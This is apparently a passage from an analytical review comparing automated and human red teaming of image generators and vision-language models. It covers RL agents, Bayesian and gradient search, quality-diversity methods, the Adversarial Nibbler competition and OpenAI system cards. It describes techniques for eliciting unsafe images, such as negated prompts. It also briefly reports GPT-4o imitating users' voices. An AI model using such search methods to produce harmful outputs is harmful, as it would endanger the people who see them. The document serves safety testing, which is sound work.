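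Even on a grid too large to cover, random search may be enough if the tester wants only a few examples. If a share f of the combinations fail, and one try is enough to recognise a failure, the chance of finding at least one in B random tries is

1 − (1 − f)^B

If 5% of combinations fail, 45 random tries give a 90% chance of finding a failure, however large the grid is. If only 0.1% fail, the same chance takes about 2,300 tries. Reinforcement learning is most useful when failures are rare, each try is expensive, and the result for one combination helps predict the results for others.

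A standard deep Q-network (DQN) is poorly suited to that last condition. It has a separate output for each combination, and training adjusts that output mainly when the agent tries the combination. In 5,000 steps, an agent can try at most a third of 15,625 combinations. The network's design also doesn't encode the similarity between a 10-degree rotation and a 15-degree one.

### Three learning algorithms on the same task

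In their October 2024 follow-up, Sagar and colleagues compared the DQN with two other algorithms on Stable Diffusion. The DQN estimates the value of each combination, while advantage actor-critic (A2C) learns a probability of choosing each one. A second network predicts the reward, and A2C makes a combination more likely when its reward exceeds the prediction. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also learns probabilities, but limits how much each update can change them.

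| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Count | 812 | 26 | 47 |
| Total reward | 362,130 | 444,624 | 437,238 |
| Entropy | 1.67 | 5.95 | 5.60 |
| Combination with the most reward | visionary mathematician, research center | visionary entrepreneur, think tank | dynamic mathematician, research center |

Sagar and colleagues conclude that the DQN finds a single failure quickly, while PPO and A2C explore more widely and suit a tester who wants many kinds of failure. They recommend PPO for mapping the whole grid.

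The figures support a less flattering reading, which the researchers do not discuss and which depends on the size of the grid. The appendix lists one set of words that makes 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 4) and another that makes 900 (9 × 10 × 10). The paper identifies the three combinations in the last row by their positions in the word lists, and no position is past the fourth. Three combinations picked at random from the larger grid would all meet that limit only about once in 2,800 times, so the agents probably used the grid of 64.

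With 64 combinations, the highest possible entropy is 6 bits, and 1,000 random choices typically give about 5.95, the same as PPO's result. PPO's Max Count is also consistent with random choice, if that figure is the number of times the agent chose its most frequent combination. In 1,000 random choices, the most frequent combination typically comes up about 25 times. PPO usually collects a large batch of results before its first update, so a run this short may have ended before it learned much.

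The DQN's figures also fit a run of about 1,000 steps, with 812 on one combination and the rest scattered. If all three runs were equally long, the DQN earned 19% less reward than PPO. PPO's average reward is then roughly the average for the whole grid, and the combination the DQN chose most must have scored about 23% below that. The DQN would therefore have spent four-fifths of its steps on a combination where the model failed less than it did on a typical one.

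One possible cause is that all the rewards were positive. If every estimate starts near zero, the first combination the agent learns about looks better than all the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it. This would be simple to test, since generating 50 new pictures from each of the 64 combinations would take about 80 minutes.

This analysis assumes that the entropies are in bits, that the runs were equally long, and that Max Count includes every time the algorithm chose the combination, not only the times it led to a failure. If the grid had 900 combinations, PPO's entropy would instead mean that PPO had narrowed its choices considerably. The paper reports one set of results per algorithm, so chance may also explain part of the difference in reward.

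#### Screening out weak actions

The follow-up also adds a step that shortens the word lists before the search. The program tries the combinations on randomly sampled prompts and adds each reward to the totals of the words in that combination. It then drops every word whose total is below the average. The appendix labels the 64 combinations as the list before screening and the 900 as the list after it. These labels are probably swapped, because screening should remove words, and every word in the short list also appears in the long one.

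The published procedure tries every combination for each sampled prompt, so the tester ends up with a score for all 900 combinations and could simply sort them. A random sample would take less computation. With 300 random combinations, each of the 29 words would appear about 30 times, and generating the pictures would take under eight minutes.

Screening can also discard a word that causes a serious failure in only one combination. Suppose "inventor" earns a reward of 100 in one of its 90 combinations and 40 in the other 89. Its average is 40.7, so if the other professions average 45, the program drops "inventor" and misses the worst failure on the grid.

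*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) looked for inputs on which a vision-language model fails when both the picture and the text change, but not when only one of them does. For models that expose their output scores, it measured how far the right answer's score was ahead of the wrong one's. Suppose this lead starts at 3, and falls by 1.6 when only the picture changes and by 1.8 when only the text changes. Adding the two effects predicts a lead of 3 − 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.4 when both change, which is a failure. This method missed only 16.5% of the joint failures. Testing one change at a time can therefore point to many joint failures, provided that the tester records scores and not just right or wrong answers.

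### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is designed for functions that are expensive to evaluate. After every few tries, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For an untried input, the Gaussian process predicts a score from the scores of similar inputs and gives a margin of uncertainty, which is wider when nothing similar has been tried. A common rule for choosing the next input is to maximise the expected improvement,

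EI(x) = E[ max( f(x) − f⁺, 0 ) ]

where f(x) is the unknown score of input x and f⁺ is the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.60. An input with a predicted score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected improvement of only 0.00004, because it will almost certainly fall short. An input with a prediction of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.20 has an expected improvement of 0.026, so the search tries that one.

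The method needs only the target model's outputs, a score for each output, and a measure of similarity between inputs. It slows down as results accumulate because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results.

Sagar and colleagues tried Bayesian optimisation and found that it tended to get stuck around one local optimum when the grid had many dimensions. They used a standard version, which they note struggles with discrete choices unless adapted. Two other studies adapted it and got better results.

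#### Searching a pool of questions

In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched for questions that draw offensive replies from chatbots. They started from large pools of ready-made questions and measured similarity with sentence embeddings. The score was the offensiveness of the reply minus a penalty for resembling earlier successes. To keep the calculation manageable, they fitted the Gaussian process to at most 1,000 past results, chosen to be unlike one another.

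The table gives the percentage of 20,000 questions that drew an offensive reply from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Two of the question pools came from language models and three from collections of dialogues.

| Search | Bloom | OPT-66B | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | Bot Adversarial Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| Gaussian process | 10.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
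| Most offensive questions first | 7.8 | 41.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian process that also sees the question's offensiveness | 12.4 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 |
| Gaussian process with word changes | 39.1 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 |

The Gaussian process found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random search. But on three of the five pools, sorting the questions by their own offensiveness matched or came within a point of the Gaussian process given the same information. Sorting requires no learning and no extra queries to the chatbot.

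The question pools limited both methods. Random search suggests that about 1,300 of the 116,000 ConvAI2 questions draw an offensive reply, so no search of 20,000 questions from that pool could have a failure rate above about 6.4%. Replacing a few words in the questions removes this limit, which probably explains most of the jump in the last row. The same classifier guided the search and counted the failures, so some of the counted failures may be classifier errors.

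The method also beat the simpler searches on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the judge was the safety filter that comes with the model and the pool held 79,000 prompts.

#### Rare failures and common ones

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of searching for failures in world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. In the main test, an agent pushes a block towards a goal, and each search looks for starting positions from which the world model's predictions go badly wrong. Each search could try 64 of the 12,016 candidate positions.

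Random search found a severe failure in 10.9% of runs, which implies, by the formula for random search, that only about 0.2% of the candidates were severe failures. A Gaussian process found one in 40.6% of runs. BasinLens, the study's own method, combines a Gaussian process with changes to one named setting at a time. It found one in 54.7% of runs, though its lead over the plain Gaussian process could be due to chance (p = 0.061). The average worst case was similar for all the methods, with error scores of 1.572 for BasinLens and 1.512 for random search, so learning mattered mainly for reaching the extreme cases.

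On a smaller grid of 431 combinations, the task was to find one of the worst 5% in 32 tries. Random search succeeded 82.8% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and neither the plain Gaussian process nor standard BasinLens did better. Two variants of BasinLens reached 96%, one by modelling pairs of settings and the other by searching around several bad cases at once. In four tests on world models of Atari games, random search or a Gaussian process did best. Shi and colleagues conclude that simple searches remain competitive when the space is small or its settings are all of one kind.

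### Following the gradient

If the tester can see inside the target model, the search can use the gradient of the judge's score instead of guessing which change will help. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the direction that makes failure more likely. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this gradient in SAGE, a method that searches both the prompts and the starting noise of image generators.

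To find prompts that fail, SAGE starts with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat", using one of 20 objects, and looks for words to add that make the object disappear from the picture. Words are discrete, so SAGE can't follow a gradient from one word to the next. Instead, it uses the gradient to adjust the next word's embedding, which is a list of numbers. A language model proposes at least 100 plausible words, and a penalty keeps the embedding close to one of them. SAGE then adds the nearest word to the prompt and repeats this for up to ten words. It also optimises the word after next, because a harmless word can make the following one more damaging.

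The noise is harder to search because the gradient has to pass back through many denoising steps and becomes too weak to use. SAGE adds a shortcut that feeds the change in the noise directly into a late step, calculates the gradient through the shortcut, and removes it before generating the final image.

The baseline for prompts was a greedy search that tried each of the language model's 100 proposed words and kept the one that most reduced a classifier's confidence that the object was present. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed a failure in 59.8% of SAGE's searches and 6.4% of the greedy ones. On DeepFloyd, which has a stronger text encoder, the figures were 52.1% and 3.5%. For each word, the greedy search evaluates about 100 candidates and SAGE makes about 100 updates, which also require gradients.

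Part of SAGE's lead may come from its judge, which used several classifiers, including one trained on outlines, while the greedy search used a single classifier. In a separate test with 40 searches, adding the outline classifier raised the share of searches with a confirmed failure from 32.5% to 77.5%. Running the greedy search with the same classifiers as SAGE would show how much the gradient contributes.

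The image generator left out the cat in 97% of pictures for the prompt "A photo of a cat fighting fish", apparently because it treated "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. It failed 66% of the time on "A photo of a cat chasing dogs" and 29% of the time on "A photo of a cat playing with dogs".

When SAGE searched the noise that Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts from, people confirmed failures in 80.7% of its searches, compared with 12.5% for a standard gradient attack. Some of these failures are common enough to find by random sampling, without a gradient. In five object categories that SAGE identified as fragile, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew unrelated pictures from 9.2% of random noise samples. At that rate, generating about 24 random pictures would give a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

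SAGE needs the generator's weights and a large graphics card, so an outside auditor cannot use it on a commercial service. Bias-Guided Prompt Search has the same drawback, although it does not need gradients.

### Keeping the best case in each cell

Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures instead of only the worst one. The tester divides the possible inputs into cells by relevant features, such as profession and setting. In each cell, the search stores the input that has failed most often so far. It alters some of the stored inputs to make new ones, and a new input replaces the stored one in its cell if it fails more often. Finding the same failure again adds nothing to the stored set, so repetition is less of a problem than with a plain reward for failure.

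*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that researchers have used MAP-Elites, the best-known method of this kind, to attack an image generator. In a detailed recent test from robotics, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Their method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers in a simulator that control features such as object positions, camera angle, light and colours.

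Q-DEG places each simulated scene in one of 10,000 cells according to the robot model's internal activations at the start of the task. The model attempts the task four times in each scene, which gives a failure rate P. A scene earns P − t, where t is a threshold for its cell that starts at 0 and changes after each try:

t ← 0.9 · t + 0.1 · max(P, t)

If three of four attempts fail on every scene in a cell, the first scene earns a reward of 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh 0.26. The falling reward pushes the search towards cells with fewer known failures. A scene in which all four attempts fail counts as P = 0, because the task may have become impossible.

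Zhao and colleagues gave each method 3,200 attempts across 800 scenes and repeated the comparison three times. The main alternative, CMA-ES, draws scenes from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those where the robot fails most, without any reward for variety. On two of the three robot models, the methods found similar numbers of scenes where the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, but Q-DEG's scenes were more varied. On the most robust model, π0.5, Q-DEG also found more such scenes. The variety measure used a separate image model, so it is better evidence of coverage than a score the search optimised directly.

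More varied scenes were not always harder. The π0.5 model succeeded in 38% of attempts in Q-DEG's scenes and 55% in those from CMA-ES, but π0-FAST succeeded in 55% of attempts in Q-DEG's scenes and 28% in those from CMA-ES.

Random search did badly when it covered the full range of settings. Of the 800 scenes it tried, an average of 0, 29 and 179 were usable for the three models, because most scenes were so unusual that the robot always failed.

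Q-DEG needs a simulator and access to activations, but the general method does not. For Stable Diffusion, a tester could treat each pair of profession and setting as a cell and score the generated images with a gender classifier.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

None of these studies of Bayesian, gradient-guided or quality-diversity search included an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They show that a search that uses its earlier results often beats one that doesn't, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning uses those results better than the alternatives.

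The same is true of *VLTest*, the broadest recent comparison on VLMs. Its search requires no training on the target's answers and was tested on eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It alters a picture and its question separately and tests each change alone. It then combines the changes, starting with those the model handled correctly on their own. With equal budgets, it found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures as two established methods, one for pictures and one for text. On image-text matching, visual reasoning and question answering, it found 91 to 197 joint failures per 1,000 calls. Comparing this search with a trained question writer, using the same number of calls to the same target, would be more informative than either study alone.

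The studies that did train an agent used weaker comparisons. The random, greedy and threshold searches in the 2024 study could not learn which changes to make. Jain and colleagues used stronger methods for comparison, including expert iteration, and reported failure rates of 47.58% for the trained writer and 39.89% for the best simpler method. However, these rates leave out the questions that the target had to answer during training.

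A tester who pays for every call should count the calls used in training. Suppose training takes 10,000 questions and the tester discards the failures found along the way. The untrained writer, with a failure rate of 32.20%, can use those 10,000 questions to find failures. After training, the trained writer needs about 21,000 questions to match the untrained writer's total. It needs about 52,000 to match the best simpler method, if that method needs no training calls. The trained writer catches up sooner in both cases if the tester keeps the failures found during training.

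Training therefore makes most sense when the tester will use the question writer many times. Once trained, the writer can immediately produce a suitable question for a new photograph, whereas SAGE has to start a new search for every prompt. It also doesn't need a ready-made pool of questions or a list of changes. For a short list of named changes, keeping a running average for each one takes less compute and is easier to check.

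## How the searches compare with manual red teaming

Developers also have people look for failures by hand. A tester types a prompt or uploads a picture, looks at the output, and decides what to try next. Like an agent, the tester learns from the target model's responses, but a tester can also notice problems that nobody thought to include in a fixed reward.

### Experts, outside testers and crowds

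Large AI companies have their own red teams. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team acts as ordinary users as well as attackers, since people also run into failures by accident. It eventually had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, a tool that automates part of the work.

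OpenAI has used outside testers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company chooses testers for their expertise. It prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and looked for experience with misleading images and social bias for DALL-E 3. Some testers explore freely, while others work through assigned topics and record each prompt, its output and a risk rating.

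Researchers can also hire testers to write a set number of prompts. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts for four VLMs. Half of the prompts included a picture, and each of these had a text-only counterpart. Seventeen annotators rated the replies for harm without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt included a picture. They rated about 62% of Pixtral 12B's replies as harmful, compared with about 11% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's.

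Text-only prompts drew slightly more harmful replies overall, but Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to prompts with pictures. Microsoft's team also tested a vision-language model that was much easier to misuse through pictures than through text. Testers therefore need to try both kinds of input on each model.

### The Adversarial Nibbler competition

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find prompts that look harmless but produce unsafe pictures. An innocent user could type such a prompt, and a filter that checks only the text would probably let it through. For example, "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" produced a bloody picture. Image generators often ignore negation, so asking for "nothing gory" can make the picture gory.

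Participants typed a prompt, and the website showed up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The pictures appeared in random order, without the generators' names. Participants could reword the prompt and try again. When they found an unsafe picture, they submitted it and answered questions about the approach they used, what the picture really showed, the type of harm and the group it targeted.

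Five professional raters then judged each submission. The participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The organisers multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score, which was higher if the prompts and failures were varied. This reward was much like the one Beutel and colleagues gave their agent, which multiplied success by novelty.

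*From Seed to Harvest* reports that the competition collected 6,105 prompts over four rounds, 3,748 of them unique. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them made 1,518 submissions. One participant made 566 of these, or 37%. A crowd's coverage can therefore depend heavily on a few people. Quaye and colleagues limited the top participant's share in their analysis.

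Many submissions did not meet the competition's goal. The published figures imply that most raters called the prompt safe but not the picture in only about 31% of submissions. In almost half, most raters did not consider the prompt safe.

### What people notice that a fixed reward misses

Quaye and colleagues also ran automatic safety classifiers on the submissions. The classifiers missed about one in seven of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe. An agent whose reward came from these classifiers would get none for finding those pictures.

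Some failures are visible only to someone with the right background. The prompt "Friday prayers" produced only pictures of Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services. Other participants showed that the generators represented African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones. A reward for nudity or gore would be zero in both cases, and a tester could write a reward for either problem only after someone had noticed it.

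People can also recognise kinds of harm that nobody has listed in advance. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. A judge that read only a transcript would have missed this, because the words could be harmless. OpenAI then built an automatic test that checks whether the model departs from its assigned voice, and an agent can use such a test as a reward.

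But human reports also need checking. Participants in *Adversarial Nibbler* reported stereotypes or bias in 407 submissions. At least one of the five raters agreed with 150 of these reports, and at least three agreed with only 3. For sexual pictures, at least three raters agreed with 769 of the 821 reports.

Quaye and colleagues suggest that judgements of bias depend on people's backgrounds and experiences. The procedure may also have contributed to the disagreement, because participants saw up to 12 pictures for a prompt while raters judged one picture at a time. If all 12 pictures for "Friday prayers" show the same religion, the participant can see the pattern but a rater cannot. Raters would have to see the whole batch to settle whether the 407 reports are failures or mistakes.

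A crowd's cultural knowledge is also limited to what its members know. Website statistics suggest that about 70% of first-round participants came from North America and Europe, and almost none from Africa. The organisers later began a campaign to recruit people in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Expanding human prompts with language models

*From Seed to Harvest*, published in July 2025, tests whether language models can extend the crowd's work. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from the competition, 250 for each of four types of harm (sexual, violent, hateful and biased). They identified seven strategies that participants had used, such as changing the place in a prompt or using vague wording.

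Four language models each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy, and a clustering program then picked four dissimilar variants from each set of 20. With 1,000 original prompts and seven strategies, the target was 28,000 new prompts. The researchers obtained 27,650 because the language models sometimes refused. Five image generators then each drew one picture per prompt, for a total of about 138,000.

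The researchers compared this mixed method, Seed2Harvest, with the human prompts and with two simpler uses of language models. In one, the models received a human prompt without a strategy, and in the other, a strategy without a human prompt. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each of three classifiers flagged. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter look for sexual content, while Q16 also covers violence, hate and bias.

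| Source of prompts | NudeNet (%) | Stable Diffusion filter (%) | Q16 (%) | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 58 |
| Language models given human prompts | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 186 |
| Language models given strategies | 51.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 130 |
| Language models given both | 30.8 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 535 |

The researchers conclude that the mixed method is about as successful as human prompts and more consistent than the two simpler methods. But the mixed method had the lowest rate of the four on two classifiers and the highest on the third, the Stable Diffusion filter. That filter's result is hard to interpret because it flagged 41% of the pictures from prompts about bias and 40% of those from sexual prompts. A filter that detected sexual content reliably should have found a much larger difference.

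The comparison also favors the human prompts. For these, the classifiers scored pictures that participants had already picked out as harmful, while for the other three methods they scored new pictures that nobody had selected. Suppose a prompt produces an unsafe picture 10% of the time. A participant who sees 12 pictures has a 72% chance of finding at least one to submit, but a single new picture has only a 10% chance of being unsafe. The researchers could remove this advantage by scoring new pictures generated from the human prompts. Until then, the table can't show whether people or language models write more effective prompts.

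The number of places rose from 58 to 535 at least partly because the mixed set is almost 28 times as large as the human one, and because one of its seven strategies was to have the language models change the place. The 186 places in the second row are a better comparison, because that set appears to be about the same size as the human one and used no strategy. So language models did name a wider range of places than the crowd. But the researchers do not report how many of those places led to unsafe pictures, and they warn that some of the new prompts may rely on stereotypes.

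Seed2Harvest uses no reinforcement learning. Its language models were not given the images their prompts produced, so they could not adapt to the image generators. The study therefore cannot show how a trained agent compares with people. It does show that language models can expand a set of human-written prompts in about 12 hours of computing, whereas the original prompts took months to collect. An agent could start from the same prompts.

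### Cost, scale and realism

An automatic search can write thousands of prompts for little more than the cost of computing. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) say they automated the search for harmless-looking prompts because crowdsourcing is impossible to scale. Quaye and colleagues likewise say they could not collect 100 times as many prompts of the same quality from people.

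Writing prompts is only part of the work, however. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, each submission went to five raters, who spent about five minutes each on it, or about 630 hours in total for 1,518 submissions. At the same rate, checking the 138,000 pictures from Seed2Harvest would take about 58,000 hours. A search on that scale has to rely on classifiers, and automation saves the most time when a program can check the answer.

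Manual testing can also harm the testers, who spend hours trying to produce disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving them mental health support and fair pay, and obtaining their informed consent. Automatic searches reduce people's exposure to this material, although they still have to look at a sample of the results.

The closest measurements of speed and success come from text models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts at security challenges built on language models. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, but successful manual attempts were typically about five times as fast. Automation helped most on challenges that required systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. Only 5.2% of users automated their attempts, and they may have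 been more skilled than the rest, so the gap in success rates does not isolate the effect of automation.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the strongest language models now match experienced human testers at making other language models misbehave. It also notes that some strategies people have discovered do not arise naturally in automated searches, yet work on many models once found. This is a reason to give an agent human discoveries to build on, even if the agent succeeds more often than human testers.

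Human testers may also write more realistic prompts. In the searches for social bias, GPT-5 rated human-written prompts as more plausible than those from automated search. But a person trying to break a model doesn't write like a typical user either, so a developer needs a sample of real requests to estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

### The human choices in an automatic search

Jain and colleagues argue that human testers focus on conspicuous objects and overlook subtle details. Their questioner did move towards finer details during training, and an agent does not get tired or bored. The paper describes the method as finding failures "without human intervention", but people made the choices that determined what it could find.

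The researchers chose everyday photographs, so the questioner could not discover failures on medical scans or engineering drawings. They required every question to have one clear answer, which excludes most questions about taste or offence. They also chose the judge and the reward weights. When they counted the skills tested, they left out any skill with 20 or fewer questions. This guards against flukes, but it would also remove the rare, unexpected discoveries that make human testers valuable.

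Likewise, the bias search by Sagar and colleagues could not have found a bias about nurses, because "nurse" was not on its list of professions. A larger list or a free choice of words eases this limit, but the language model that writes the prompts was trained on text written by people and may favour the subjects most common in it.

The choice of judge can change which search appears best. Ma and colleagues scored several automatic searches on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with three judges. One search, FLIRT, had a success rate of 50.1% with Gemma 3 as the judge, 43.4% with LLaVA Guard and 1.3% with Google's SafeSearch. It scored higher than another search, ART, with the first two judges but slightly lower with SafeSearch.

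A human tester makes new choices with every prompt, but the designer of an automatic search makes most of them at the start, so automation moves human bias to an earlier stage. An advantage is that other people can inspect the designer's choices and repeat the search with different ones. But a mistake in the reward affects every prompt, whereas testers with different backgrounds may correct one another's oversights.

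### What OpenAI reports about its image generators

OpenAI has published a rare side-by-side comparison of human and automated prompts. In March 2025 it added image generation to GPT-4o, using a model that produces a picture piece by piece instead of by diffusion. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the system on thousands of conversations from outside testers, thousands of artificial ones, and a third set of prompts meant to reflect real use. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results, first with only the filters on prompts and pictures, then with the chat model also able to refuse.

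| Source of prompts | Filters only (%) | Filters and refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Automated | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 |

OpenAI describes the human and automated results as similar, which is reasonable for the overall figures with refusals, but the results for individual types of harm differ more. With filters only, human prompts about violence, abuse or hate produced unsafe results 8.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for automated prompts. Each set had more than 1,200 examples, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For instructions for illegal activities, automated prompts produced unsafe results more often (2.8%, compared with 0.1% for human prompts), but the human set had only 25 examples.

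The prompts meant to reflect real use produced the most unsafe results. A system's success against deliberate attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with ordinary users.

This comparison still does not show whether people or programs are better at finding failures. OpenAI reran the testers' conversations as a fixed test, so the testers could not adapt to the safeguards being evaluated. An automatic grader scored the results by type of harm, but the company does not report how many different failure modes each set exposed. The automated prompts came from OpenAI's content rules, and the company does not mention training an agent to write them.

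OpenAI's 2026 reports give results for automated tests only. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), the company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times, and its consensus was that 685 broke the rules. The safeguards missed 27 of those, or 0.9% of all pictures.

OpenAI had a bioweapons specialist examine pictures containing biological information, and the specialist found that a few were accurate enough that they might help a novice do harm. The company then applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. A general-purpose grader could easily miss the danger in such pictures, because recognising it requires knowing whether the information is correct.

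OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports unsafe rates of 1.09% and 1.41% for two new models, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI may also have used human testers for these releases, but it published no red-teaming results from them.

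### How to run a fair comparison

No published study appears to have compared a trained agent with human testers on the same VLM or image generator. Jain and colleagues compared their questioner only with other automatic methods, and so did Ma and colleagues.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes two obstacles to comparing automatic searches with manual red teaming. Human testers range from beginners to experts, so an average over a large group can understate human ability. An automatic search may also make many times more attempts than a person, so success per attempt is a poor measure of which is more efficient.

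A fair comparison would give the agent and the human testers the same budget. The agent's budget would cover setting up the search, training the agent and every call to the target model, while the testers' would cover recruitment, pay and support. Suppose an agent costs $6,000 to set up and train and then $0.50 per prompt, while testers cost $5 per prompt. The totals are equal at 6,000 / (5 − 0.5), or about 1,330 prompts. Testers would be cheaper for a smaller test and the agent for a larger one, so researchers should report results at several budgets.

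A study comparing human testers with trained agents should give both the same version of the target model, the same instructions and the same access. It would need several teams of testers and several separately trained agents, because otherwise one talented person or one lucky training run could decide the result. It should report results for the best team as well as the typical one. Testers and agents should also be free to submit harms that the instructions don't mention. To find such harms among the agents' outputs, people would need to review a random sample, including outputs with low rewards.

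The judges should see the submissions in random order, without knowing who or what produced them, as in the study by Van Doren and Ford. For image generators, the researchers should first generate new pictures from every submitted prompt, so that neither side benefits from having picked the worst picture. When the reported failure is a bias, the judges should see the whole batch of pictures, and some of the judges should belong to the groups concerned.

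The researchers would then measure frequency as the share of each side's prompts that the judges confirm as failures. To measure coverage, people who don't know which side found each failure would sort the confirmed failures into failure modes. A larger collection usually contains more failure modes, so the researchers should compare equally large random samples of failures from each side.

The overlap between the testers' findings and the agent's would also help estimate how many failure modes both had missed. Suppose the testers find 30 failure modes and the agent finds 40, with 12 in common. The testers have found 12 of the agent's 40, or 30%. If they found the same share of all failure modes, the total would be 30 / 0.30 = 100. Together, the testers and the agent have found 58, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The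 estimate is too low if the testers and the agent tend to find the same easy failures, which is likely here.

The study should also include a group in which testers use part of the budget to find new kinds of failure and an agent uses the rest to search for more examples of them. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar approach for DALL-E 3, in which GPT-4 expanded the testers' prompts into a larger automatic test. If this group found more failure modes than testers or an agent alone on the same budget, that would be good evidence for combining them.

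## Using the found failures to repair the model

Once a search has found inputs on which a model fails, a developer can fine-tune the model on them, adjusting its weights with a short round of extra training. Sagar and colleagues designed their 2024 method around this step. The agent draws the failure map, and a person picks one to four failures to reduce. The developer then fine-tunes the model and runs the search again. If the new map still shows a failure that matters, the person picks it and the loop repeats.

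The researchers consider failures reduced if the average gap between the model's output and the human one shrinks on the picked changes, A*:

E[ Δ( m(y_human), m(y_new) | A* ) ] < E[ Δ( m(y_human), m(y_old) | A* ) ]

Here y_old and y_new are the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. The condition covers only the picked changes, so a repair that halves the failures on dark photographs and doubles them on rotated ones would satisfy it. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one failure may increase another, and they rely on further rounds to address this.

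In the published experiments, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the failure at the top of its map. A program could have made that choice, so the experiments do not show how much human judgement adds.

### Repairing the image generator

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction alongside them. For an input x, a layer's output becomes

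h = W₀x + BAx

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 1,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 1,000, so training adjusts only 32,000 numbers. This helps the model keep what it already knew, although the correction affects every prompt and not only those used in training.

The training pictures came from another image generator, DALL-E 3. The researchers added male and female terms to its prompts to get equal numbers of men and women. After fine-tuning, the ratio of men to women in Stable Diffusion's pictures fell from 1.65 (62% men) to 1.16 (54% men). The number of pictures in which a viewer could not tell the person's gender fell by 43%.

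A drop from 62% to 54% would be distinguishable from chance only if each percentage were based on at least about 250 people. The two improvements may also be connected. Suppose 100 pictures show 50 men, 30 women and 20 people of unclear gender. If fine-tuning makes nine of those 20 recognisable as women, the ratio of men to women falls from 1.67 to 1.28, even though the generator draws as many men as before.

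After the repair, the worst combination changed from a distinctive artist in a research center to a distinctive scientist in a corporate office. The bias towards male scientists may have existed before the repair, since a similar version of Stable Diffusion produced more men for scientists than for artists. The appendix gives "unique artist" as the training prompt, so the repair may have targeted a similar combination rather than the worst one. The training pictures covered all 21 sentence templates, which left none for testing whether the repair works with new wording.

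### Repairing summarisers and classifiers

After fine-tuning, BART's worst edit changed from deleting a random word to repeating one, and T5's changed from repeating a random word to removing punctuation. Further rounds of fine-tuning changed the worst edit again. Fine-tuning on many edits together did not solve the problem either. According to the appendix, it leads to high rewards, which means more failures.

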